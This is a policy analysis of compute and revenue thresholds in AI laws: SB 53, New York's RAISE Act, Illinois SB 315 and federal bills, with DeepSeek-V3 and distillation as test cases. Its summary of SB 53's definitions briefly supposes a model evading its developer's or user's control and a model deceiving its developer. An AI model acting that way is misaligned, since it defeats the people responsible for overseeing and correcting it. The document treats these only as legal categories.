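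Heim and Koessler also recommend updating thresholds, but lowering the EU's threshold to 3 × 10^24 to cover V3 would bring in many other models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above even the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The EU can instead designate individual models below the threshold. SB 1047's discarded benchmark clause might eventually have covered models like V3.

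Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute. Epoch AI doubts that learning from leading developers' methods can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that could copy every innovation immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and its rivals would move further ahead in that time.

If that is right, the most capable models should still usually be large, and a threshold could cover only those. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in autumn 2024, defends thresholds on this basis. It says thresholds are for "anticipated" risks, such as help with biological weapons that no current model can give but a future one might. It proposes that regulators have the largest new models tested for such abilities, restrict only those that fail, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing. It argues that testing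 every model would ruin many start-ups and find few additional dangers.

On this view, V3 was not much of a failure for the threshold, because GPT-4o or Claude could already do most of what V3 could. This seems the best defence of a compute threshold, but such a threshold gives regulators only an early warning. If a dangerous ability appears in a large model and then in a cheaper one a few months later, the second developer has no duties under the law. DeepSeek also published V3's weights, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

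### Help from other models

V3 also learned from R1, another DeepSeek model, through a process called distillation. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained an older model, V2.5, on data produced with R1's help. V2.5's score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its answers on MATH-500 also became about twice as long on average. Distillation therefore probably explains some of V3's lead in mathematics, but it doesn't explain how DeepSeek did the pre-training so cheaply.

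A company could deliberately use distillation to get around a threshold. Before V3's release, Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* described a developer that trains a "teacher" model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offers it in the EU, and sells only a smaller "student" there. Harned adds that the Act's capability criteria might still cover the student.

One version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a model above its thresholds. That is very unlikely to have included models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, because a training run at the act's compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have taken more than four years on the cluster used for V3.

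### Reasoning models and GPT-5

The early-warning defence relies on the assumption that new abilities appear first in the models with the most training compute, which has become less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor but outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding. The compute comparison is an outside estimate, and the exact figures are uncertain.

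The explanation is reasoning training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers everything afterwards. New methods then made post-training much more productive. In an illustration with round numbers, Epoch AI describes a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. That developer could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, a roughly tenfold saving. Epoch AI warns that the saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

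Epoch AI also notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which puts them below 10^26 FLOP. Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies. A regulator looking for new dangers only above 10^26 FLOP would have missed many of the leading models in this period.

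The shift to smaller training runs may be temporary. Epoch AI expected developers to run out of cheap gains from post-training within little more than a year and then return to larger runs. It thought OpenAI had used a smaller model for GPT-5 mainly because competition left no time to apply the new post-training methods at GPT-4.5's scale.

How a law counts compute also matters more as post-training grows. Post-training took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, so Heim and Koessler's proposal to count pre-training alone would barely change its total. If a model used as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training, their method would exclude half the total, while the EU's cumulative count would include all of it.

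Neither method counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to improve a model's answers without further training, such as having it write out its reasoning or generate many answers and keep the best. Users can also combine models. Harned describes researchers who linked six openly available models and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality, although each of the six was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

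Transformer suggests also counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or covering models with similar capabilities, though it calls the capability clause in particular "a bit of a fudge". Reinforcement learning compute is straightforward to count because it is used before release. Inference compute is harder to count because a developer can't know in advance how much a customer will use on a question.

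### Cheaper models in 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are still close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by four months on average, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. If a regulator discovered a dangerous hacking ability in a leading closed model, it might have about half a year before people could download a model with the same ability.

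Newer open models are also more useful than DeepSeek's were. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth.

Reliable public compute estimates are scarce for the strong models of 2026, so it is harder to say which are below 10^26 FLOP. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 plausibly are. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, thirty times as many as V3 used. Pre-training a model with three times V3's active parameters on twice as much text would take only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but a fifth of the American one. A long period of reasoning training could add a lot to that total, so neither model can be confirmed as below 10^26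 until its developer publishes the figures.

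## California SB 53: compute for the model, revenue for the company

California kept its compute threshold of 10^26 operations despite the release of DeepSeek-V3. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act mostly requires developers to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent harm. It uses compute to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine how much their developers have to disclose.

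### The definitions

In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out three definitions:

- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A **frontier developer** has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.
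- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A climate model would therefore not qualify, however much compute its developer used to train it.

The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. It would be below the threshold if the law counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed.

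A start-up that builds on someone else's model should not count as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself use enough compute. For example, a start-up that downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 has a frontier model but isn't a frontier developer. The original developer's obligations for the altered copy are less clear. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked for a clause ending those obligations once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified the model. Their letter is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025).

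The revenue test counts all of the company's sales in the previous year, including those unrelated to AI. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing stays in the lower tier. A fast-growing company reaches the upper tier late. If it has revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a conglomerate can't avoid the upper tier by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no revenue.

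SB 53 treats the three invented companies from the discussion of "and" and "or" tests differently. The AI lab, with a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and revenue of $4 billion, is a large frontier developer. The start-up, with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and revenue of $20 million, is a frontier developer with lighter duties. The bank has no duties, because its biggest model took 10^22 operations and revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer.

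### What each tier has to do

| Duty | Frontier developer outside the upper tier | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a frontier model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
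| Risks from using its own models internally | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to the state in writing |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing false about how it follows its framework |
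| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

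The lower tier's duties are much lighter. Its release report need not cover risk, and most developers would publish nearly everything in it anyway to attract customers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the committee describes as a penalty for large frontier developers only. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of compute cost, or $14 million for a run that cost $140 million.

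Senator Wiener told the committee that the whistleblower protections also apply to smaller models, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's analysis describes those protections as covering only employees of frontier developers. Both statements can be right if he meant smaller models at companies that also have a frontier model. Employees of companies with only small models would then have no protection under SB 53.

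### July 2025: a revenue test to spare start-ups

SB 53 was a whistleblower bill when the California Senate passed it on 28 May 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The expert working group that Newsom had convened after the SB 1047 veto published its final report in June, and by 8 July Wiener had added safety disclosure duties based partly on the report.

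The trigger then changed twice in two months:

| Text (2025) | Developers covered | Models covered | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Any with a model above 10^26 operations | All the developer's foundation models | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
| Committee amendments, 16 July | The same, but only with revenue above $100 million | All the developer's foundation models | The Attorney General, from 2027 |
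| 5 September | Any with a model above 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million | Only models above 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

The $100 million revenue test came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Wiener agreed to it. The committee explained in its July analysis that it wanted to avoid burdening small start-ups. It took the figure from Anthropic, which had mentioned it in a proposal for transparency rules nine days before the hearing.

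The revenue test would have exempted few start-ups in 2025. A run of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a company with revenue under $100 million would find hard to pay without investors' money. Wiener told the committee that the companies above the threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. If the price fell to 50 cents per chip-hour, many more small companies could afford the same run.

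As computing got cheaper, SB 1047's cost test would have exempted models that cost too little to train. Under SB 53, any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, whatever it cost, and the exemption depends on the company's revenue. This seems the better design, because cheaper chips don't make a model less dangerous, but they may mean that a much smaller company has to do the paperwork.

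### What the working group had advised

The committee also justified the revenue test by citing the working group's doubts about compute. It quoted the conclusion of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter. In explaining the amendment, the committee did not mention that the report also warned against thresholds based on developer size.

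In their September letter, the business groups quoted the warning at length and argued that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size", since small companies can build dangerous models too. Like the working group, they gave DeepSeek as their example.

DeepSeek is a poor example because DeepSeek-V3 was far below the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought it under the law. The start-up with a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been a better example. The letter also inaccurately said that the September text covered models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, though smaller developers do not have to publish a risk assessment.

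SB 53 is closer to the working group's advice than the letter suggests. The group worried about covering large companies from other industries, but under SB 53 a company's revenue matters only if it has a frontier model. The group also worried about missing small AI companies, which the lower tier partly addresses. In comments on a draft of the group's report, the Institute for Law & AI likewise preferred combining compute thresholds with other metrics over using thresholds based on the developer.

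The working group's support for compute was also more limited than some summaries imply. Inside Global Tech reports that the group thought training compute may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. But in the passage the committee quoted, the group was comparing compute only with other measures of what goes into a model, such as dataset size or money spent. It found those measures hard to compare across developers, which counts against SB 1047's cost test.

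### September 2025: fewer models, and a second tier

A floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) shows that the threshold had risen to $500 million by 2 September. Three days later, amendments split developers into two tiers, excluded models below 10^26 operations, and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered.

The committee attributed these changes to "opposition concerns" without saying who had asked for which. Wiener told the hearing that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither said who had proposed the $500 million threshold. It is unlikely to have addressed the business groups' written objection, because they wanted the law to focus on model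 risk and a higher revenue threshold moves it further from that.

The committee called the September bill narrower, which is true for most companies. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would have had all the duties under the July amendments but now has only the light ones. For one with revenue of $50 million, the September text is stricter, because the July amendments would have exempted it completely. Billen presented the new duties for small developers as a step towards the working group's recommendations.

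Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked about malicious developers with less than $500 million in revenue, who would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", and that every frontier developer would have some obligation. His reply describes the compromise fairly but doesn't fully answer her question, because a small company with a dangerous frontier model has to report an incident after it happens, while the duties meant to catch danger beforehand apply only to large companies.

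The bill passed the committee by 12 votes to 1. On 13 September the Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### How close it came to regulating companies

Excluding smaller models changed the law more than the new revenue figure did. Under the July text, a company that trained one model above 10^26 operations had duties covering all its foundation models, though it could leave some out of its safety protocol if it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. Under the September text, a large frontier developer can release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without a transparency report, even if it is the developer's most capable model yet.

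Distillation and reasoning training make this more likely. The act encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

The July text was therefore closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large AI developers rather than particular models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published that proposal in 2025, but the committee did not cite it when explaining its definitions in July or September. The committee relied on the working group's report throughout. The drafters may well have known about the proposal, since Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was one of the working group's three leaders. But his group warned against general company-size thresholds, so the connection is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the bill.

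Parts of the final act still fit a company-based approach. A large frontier developer has to describe its internal governance, its security for unreleased models and the risks of using its models in-house, whether or not it releases a product. But these duties apply only to companies that train a frontier model, so a company that spent billions of dollars on AI research but kept every training run below 10^26 operations would have none of them.

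### Capability becomes something to disclose

SB 1047 originally had a capability clause in its trigger, but the clause was later removed. SB 53 does not use capability to decide who is covered. It does require a large frontier developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does to reduce that risk. When the developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of these assessments and their results.

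The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the capability thresholds in July, after noticing that developers already used them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that some of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee argued that if companies disclosed their thresholds, outside experts could test the models against them and check the companies' claims.

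This arrangement avoids the main problem with SB 1047's benchmark clause, which would have required developers to predict a model's performance before training it. Under SB 53, a developer can tell from its compute budget that it will have duties, and it measures capability once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a filter in this way, followed by a capability assessment. But under SB 53 the company assesses capability by its own standard, and the state sets no pass mark and cannot block a release because of the result.

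A company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without the bill, competition would push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 stops a company from quietly abandoning a published commitment, but the company can still replace it with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

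The September amendments also dropped a useful reporting duty. Under the July amendments, a developer would have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. In the final text, a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, so a model gaining the ability to help build a biological weapon does not count as one until someone is hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

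### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the three definitions. It must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider standards elsewhere. It can recommend new numbers or new criteria, including capability. This reflects the working group's advice that policymakers need a way "to change the metrics altogether", but only the legislature can change the definitions.

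The July bill would have given the Attorney General a stronger but narrower power than the Department of Technology has. The Attorney General could have rewritten the definition by regulation, taking into account how early a developer would know it was covered, how simple the test was and whether outsiders could verify it. These factors closely match the working group's criteria for judging a threshold. But the regulation could not have extended to developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier, even if they posed a catastrophic risk. For those developers, the Attorney General could only have sent the legislature a proposal. The Department of Technology may recommend covering them, but its recommendations are not binding.

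The threshold is slow to change because it depends on the legislature. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature follows the same timetable as for SB 53, the new figure would apply from January 2028, two years after the act took effect. At the nine-month halving rate cited earlier, a developer could by then use about 1.6 × 10^25 operations to match a 2026 model trained with 10^26.

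### Who is covered in practice

The committee's summary of the bill includes no duty to register with the state, so outsiders have to infer which companies are covered. The act applies to companies doing business in California, wherever they are based. xAI most clearly meets the compute criterion, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and Grok 4 are well above the threshold. Claude Opus 4 may or may not be above it, but Anthropic described the bill in its support letter as governing developers "like Anthropic".

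Published frameworks are only a rough guide to which companies SB 53 covers. A company may have published one voluntarily, as Anthropic and several of its competitors had done before the law passed. If a company has not published one, it may be below a threshold or breaking the law, and the state would need its training records, and perhaps its accounts, to find out which.

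## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: from training cost to revenue

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, when California's SB 53 was still a bill about whistleblowers. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, used the same compute and cost tests as SB 1047 and added a clause for models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with the text of SB 53, which has neither a cost test nor a distillation clause.

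### The definitions of June 2025

Two definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) determined who was covered:

- A **frontier model** is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the compute cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". A model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to such a model also counts, if its own compute cost exceeds $5 million.
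- A **large developer** "has trained at least one frontier model" and has spent "over one hundred million dollars in compute costs in aggregate" on training frontier models.

The duties applied only to large developers, which had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and could not deploy it if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from an AI committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploying" included a company's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

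Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average published US cloud prices. This was a little clearer than SB 1047's "average market price", since outsiders can look up published prices. It also meant that a Chinese developer could not lower its figure by citing cheaper computing in China. The text left unclear whether the 10^26 operations included reinforcement learning after the main run, which SB 53 does count.

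The total-spending test was redundant for most developers, because anyone with a non-distilled frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on that model alone. The test affected only companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

### What the distillation clause would have covered

A small "student" model distilled from a larger "teacher" can come close to the teacher's performance with much less compute, so a threshold of 10^26 operations may not cover it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had warned California's working group of this in its comments on the group's draft report.

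The clause in effect set a much lower compute threshold for distilled models. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys

($5 million ÷ $2) × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a twenty-eighth of 10^26. An early draft, which the New York State Senate published in March 2025, had no $5 million minimum, so even a large developer's smallest distilled models would have counted.

Suppose a lab distils a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations into a cheaper one, using 10^25 operations that cost about $14 million. Under the June text, the cheaper model would also have been a frontier model, so the lab would have needed a safety protocol for it and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the lab can release the same model without a transparency report. Developers commonly sell small versions of their largest models, so covering such models would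 probably have been the clause's main effect.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview about an earlier draft, however, Bores said the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He accepted that it would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, because he believed V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1, which was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wanted it to cover "a DeepSeek like thing in the future" trained on a larger model's outputs.

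The clause would have done this badly because duties also depended on a developer's total spending. V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million is just above the $5 million minimum, so a similar model distilled from a large enough teacher would have counted as a frontier model. But its developer would have needed 18 such models to pass $100 million in total and become a large developer. Bores himself gave the example of 20 distilled models at $5 million each. A foreign start-up with a single cheap, very capable distilled model would have had no duties.

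The wording was also limited to "supervised" techniques and to students smaller than their teachers, so a developer could have avoided it by training a student of the same size. The student also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher. This was a capability criterion, but the bill named no benchmark and did not define how similar the two models had to be.

A company that distilled someone else's model would often not have known whether the clause applied, because that depended on the original model's training compute and cost, which developers increasingly keep secret. The state would also have had to prove that the distillation took place. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee about a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. The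 report is evidence that companies distill models without the developer's consent, but Anthropic was reporting on its own service, and New York would have had no comparable access to it.

The AI Alliance, the coalition that had also campaigned against SB 1047, argued that the clause would hurt open-source developers. It claimed that a developer would have to assess and reduce the risks of every smaller model distilled from its own, which it called "clearly an impossibility". This overstates the duty. The safety protocol had to describe how the developer tested whether others could use its model to create another, more dangerous frontier model, but the duties for a distilled model fell on the company that trained it, if that company was a large developer. The coalition's campaign page also suggests that anyone spending more than $5 million on a distilled model was covered, omitting the $100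 million total.

Its complaint that the bill excluded "smaller foreign developers" because of what they spent, regardless of what their models could do, is more accurate. But that complaint is hard to reconcile with its objection to the distillation clause, which was the bill's only attempt to cover cheaper models.

### How California's text replaced New York's

The bill's sponsors claim in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Newsio (2025) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that launched with more than $100 million, announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores's campaign for Congress. Bores said the fund wanted to make an example of him.

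Berman and Oberfield (2025) write that the bill reached Hochul only in December and that "vigorous negotiations" followed. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she first proposed a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. Legislators refused, and the two sides settled on the California text with some additions. She signed the June bill on 19 December, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year.

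Hochul gave two reasons. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In a public statement reported by the IAPP, she said the law would create "a unified benchmark" with California while the federal government failed to act. She signed it a week after President Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

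The first reason is a fair criticism of the duties, since companies would have had to guess what a court would consider an "unreasonable risk". But it doesn't explain the change of trigger, because $100 million of compute is about as specific as $500 million of revenue. The wish for a common standard explains that change. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), saying it would reduce "patchwork policy". It isn't clear that anyone lobbied for the revenue test in particular, and it may have come with the rest of California's text.

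The sponsors presented the result as a win. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The replacement text, from the New York State Senate (2026), partly supports them, though their additions concern reporting and enforcement, not which models the law covers:

| | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended in 2026 | California SB 53 |
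|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Above 10^26 operations, including later training | Same as amended New York |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Other frontier developers | No duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
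| Dangerous models | Ban on deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Link to the state | Model developed, deployed or operating there | Same | No such condition for models |
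| Universities | Exempt for academic research | New York universities exempt for AI research | No exemption |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers | None |

The shorter reporting deadline matters less than it seems because the amended act covers fewer incidents. Under the June text, a company had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended act generally requires a death, an injury or other actual harm, as California does. Developers must report a disaster to New York sooner than to California, but they don't have to report most of the near-misses that the June bill covered. One useful addition is that the 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so developers can't wait until they are certain.

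### Whom the switch to revenue spares

According to City & State, the revenue test benefits AI companies with a lot of venture capital but few sales, and companies in countries such as China, whose revenue is generally lower. The invented start-up has revenue of $20 million and trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run cost about $280 million, so the June text would have given the start-up all the duties of a large developer. It now has only light duties, like those of California's lower tier, and is not subject to the fines, which apply only to large frontier developers.

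Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as narrowing the group of large developers, which is right at current prices. If computing gets cheaper, the change could instead widen the group. At $1 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so the June text would have exempted a company with $10 billion in revenue that had trained only one such model, while the amended act covers it fully. The amendment also gave duties to small frontier developers that had none before, though only a company with outside funding is likely to have a model that large and revenue below $500 million.

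The RAISE Act's bigger loss is the distillation clause, because no revenue threshold can replace it. Under the amended act, a company with billions in revenue has no duties for a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however closely its capabilities match those of the model it was distilled from.

The amendment also dropped the June text's rule that a company acquiring all the rights to a frontier model took over the large developer's duties. The amended text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, such a model, so a company that only buys one does not seem to qualify.

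### Geography, universities and registration

New York's law applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* contrasts this with SB 53, which has no such limit. The condition hardly matters for released models, because any chatbot available to New Yorkers meets it. But it could exclude a model that a company trains and uses only at its California offices, which would leave a gap in New York's requirement that large developers report on the risks of using their models internally.

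The university exemption has little effect for now, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs more than a university is likely to spend on one model. The AI Alliance objected that a dangerous model is just as dangerous if academics build it. That is true, but it would matter only if universities could afford to build such a model. The amendment limits the exemption to universities in New York and extends it to Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

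The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The provisions creating the office take effect the same day, and the act sets no earlier period for filing. The developer must name its owners and contacts, pay a share of the office's costs and renew the statement at least every two years.

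The text sets no safety test for registration, so registration is not a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for any company in the upper tier. Registration will still help outsiders, because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and California has no such list. New York's list will not include smaller frontier developers, and the state may learn of these developers only from their own transparency reports.

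Gluck points out that the office can write regulations, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. That power covers how the act works and what companies must report, but it doesn't appear to let the office change the 10^26 operations or $500 million figures. The office can recommend updates in its annual reports, the first due at the start of 2028.

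### Illinois adds audits to the same trigger

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state with transparency, safety and reporting duties for large AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says legislators modelled the act largely on the California and New York laws.

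Illinois SB 315's trigger has the same two tiers and $500 million revenue threshold as California's, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The lower tier depends on training a "frontier model", which California defines by 10^26 operations. According to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, Illinois, like New York, requires large developers to register and pay fees, and sets fines of up to $3 million per violation.

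The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states does. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would become a large frontier developer in January 2029 and be subject to the audit rule from about the start of April. The rest of the act takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, the duty to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028.

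Greenberg Traurig says that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report. Rewind 93.5 reports that late amendments, made in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, clarified who can be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

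In the podcast interview, Bores had described a third-party audit as one of his bill's four main requirements, but it was gone by the time New York's legislature passed the bill. Illinois has therefore enacted an audit requirement that New York considered and dropped. Audits address the weakness of self-reporting, because an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own framework, but they help less when the framework commits the developer to little.

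When Illinois acted, no state had put into force a different combination of criteria for frontier developers. California's SB 1047 and New York's June text had each passed with a joint test of compute and training cost, but neither version took effect. The states that followed California's definitions have added duties for essentially the same companies. Crowell & Moring note that each of the three states' laws applies to any developer whose models are accessible there, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. Because the laws share a trigger, those companies need to work out only once whether they are covered, but all three laws very probably miss the same capable models below 10^26 operations.

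## US federal bills, 2023 to 2026: from compute tiers to spending tiers

Members of Congress have introduced bills on advanced AI since 2023, but by October 2026 Congress had not passed a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The early bills based coverage on the number of users or on training compute. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but whether a developer has heavier duties depends largely on its spending on AI. California, New York and Illinois use revenue instead of spending.

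### Users, compute and dangerous fields, 2023 to 2025

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. The bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what companies must disclose about their models, including the training data. It covered companies whose foundation models had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. Its definition of a foundation model largely followed Executive Order 14110's, but set the minimum at about one billion parameters instead of tens of billions.

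This alternative test suited a bill about informing users and copyright holders, because a widely used model affects them whatever its size. It would have been a poor test for catastrophic risk, because it missed unreleased models. It was also easy to meet, since a few hundred regular users could generate 100,000 outputs a month, or about 3,300 a day. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025, and its 2026 successor, H.R. 8094, has not become law either.

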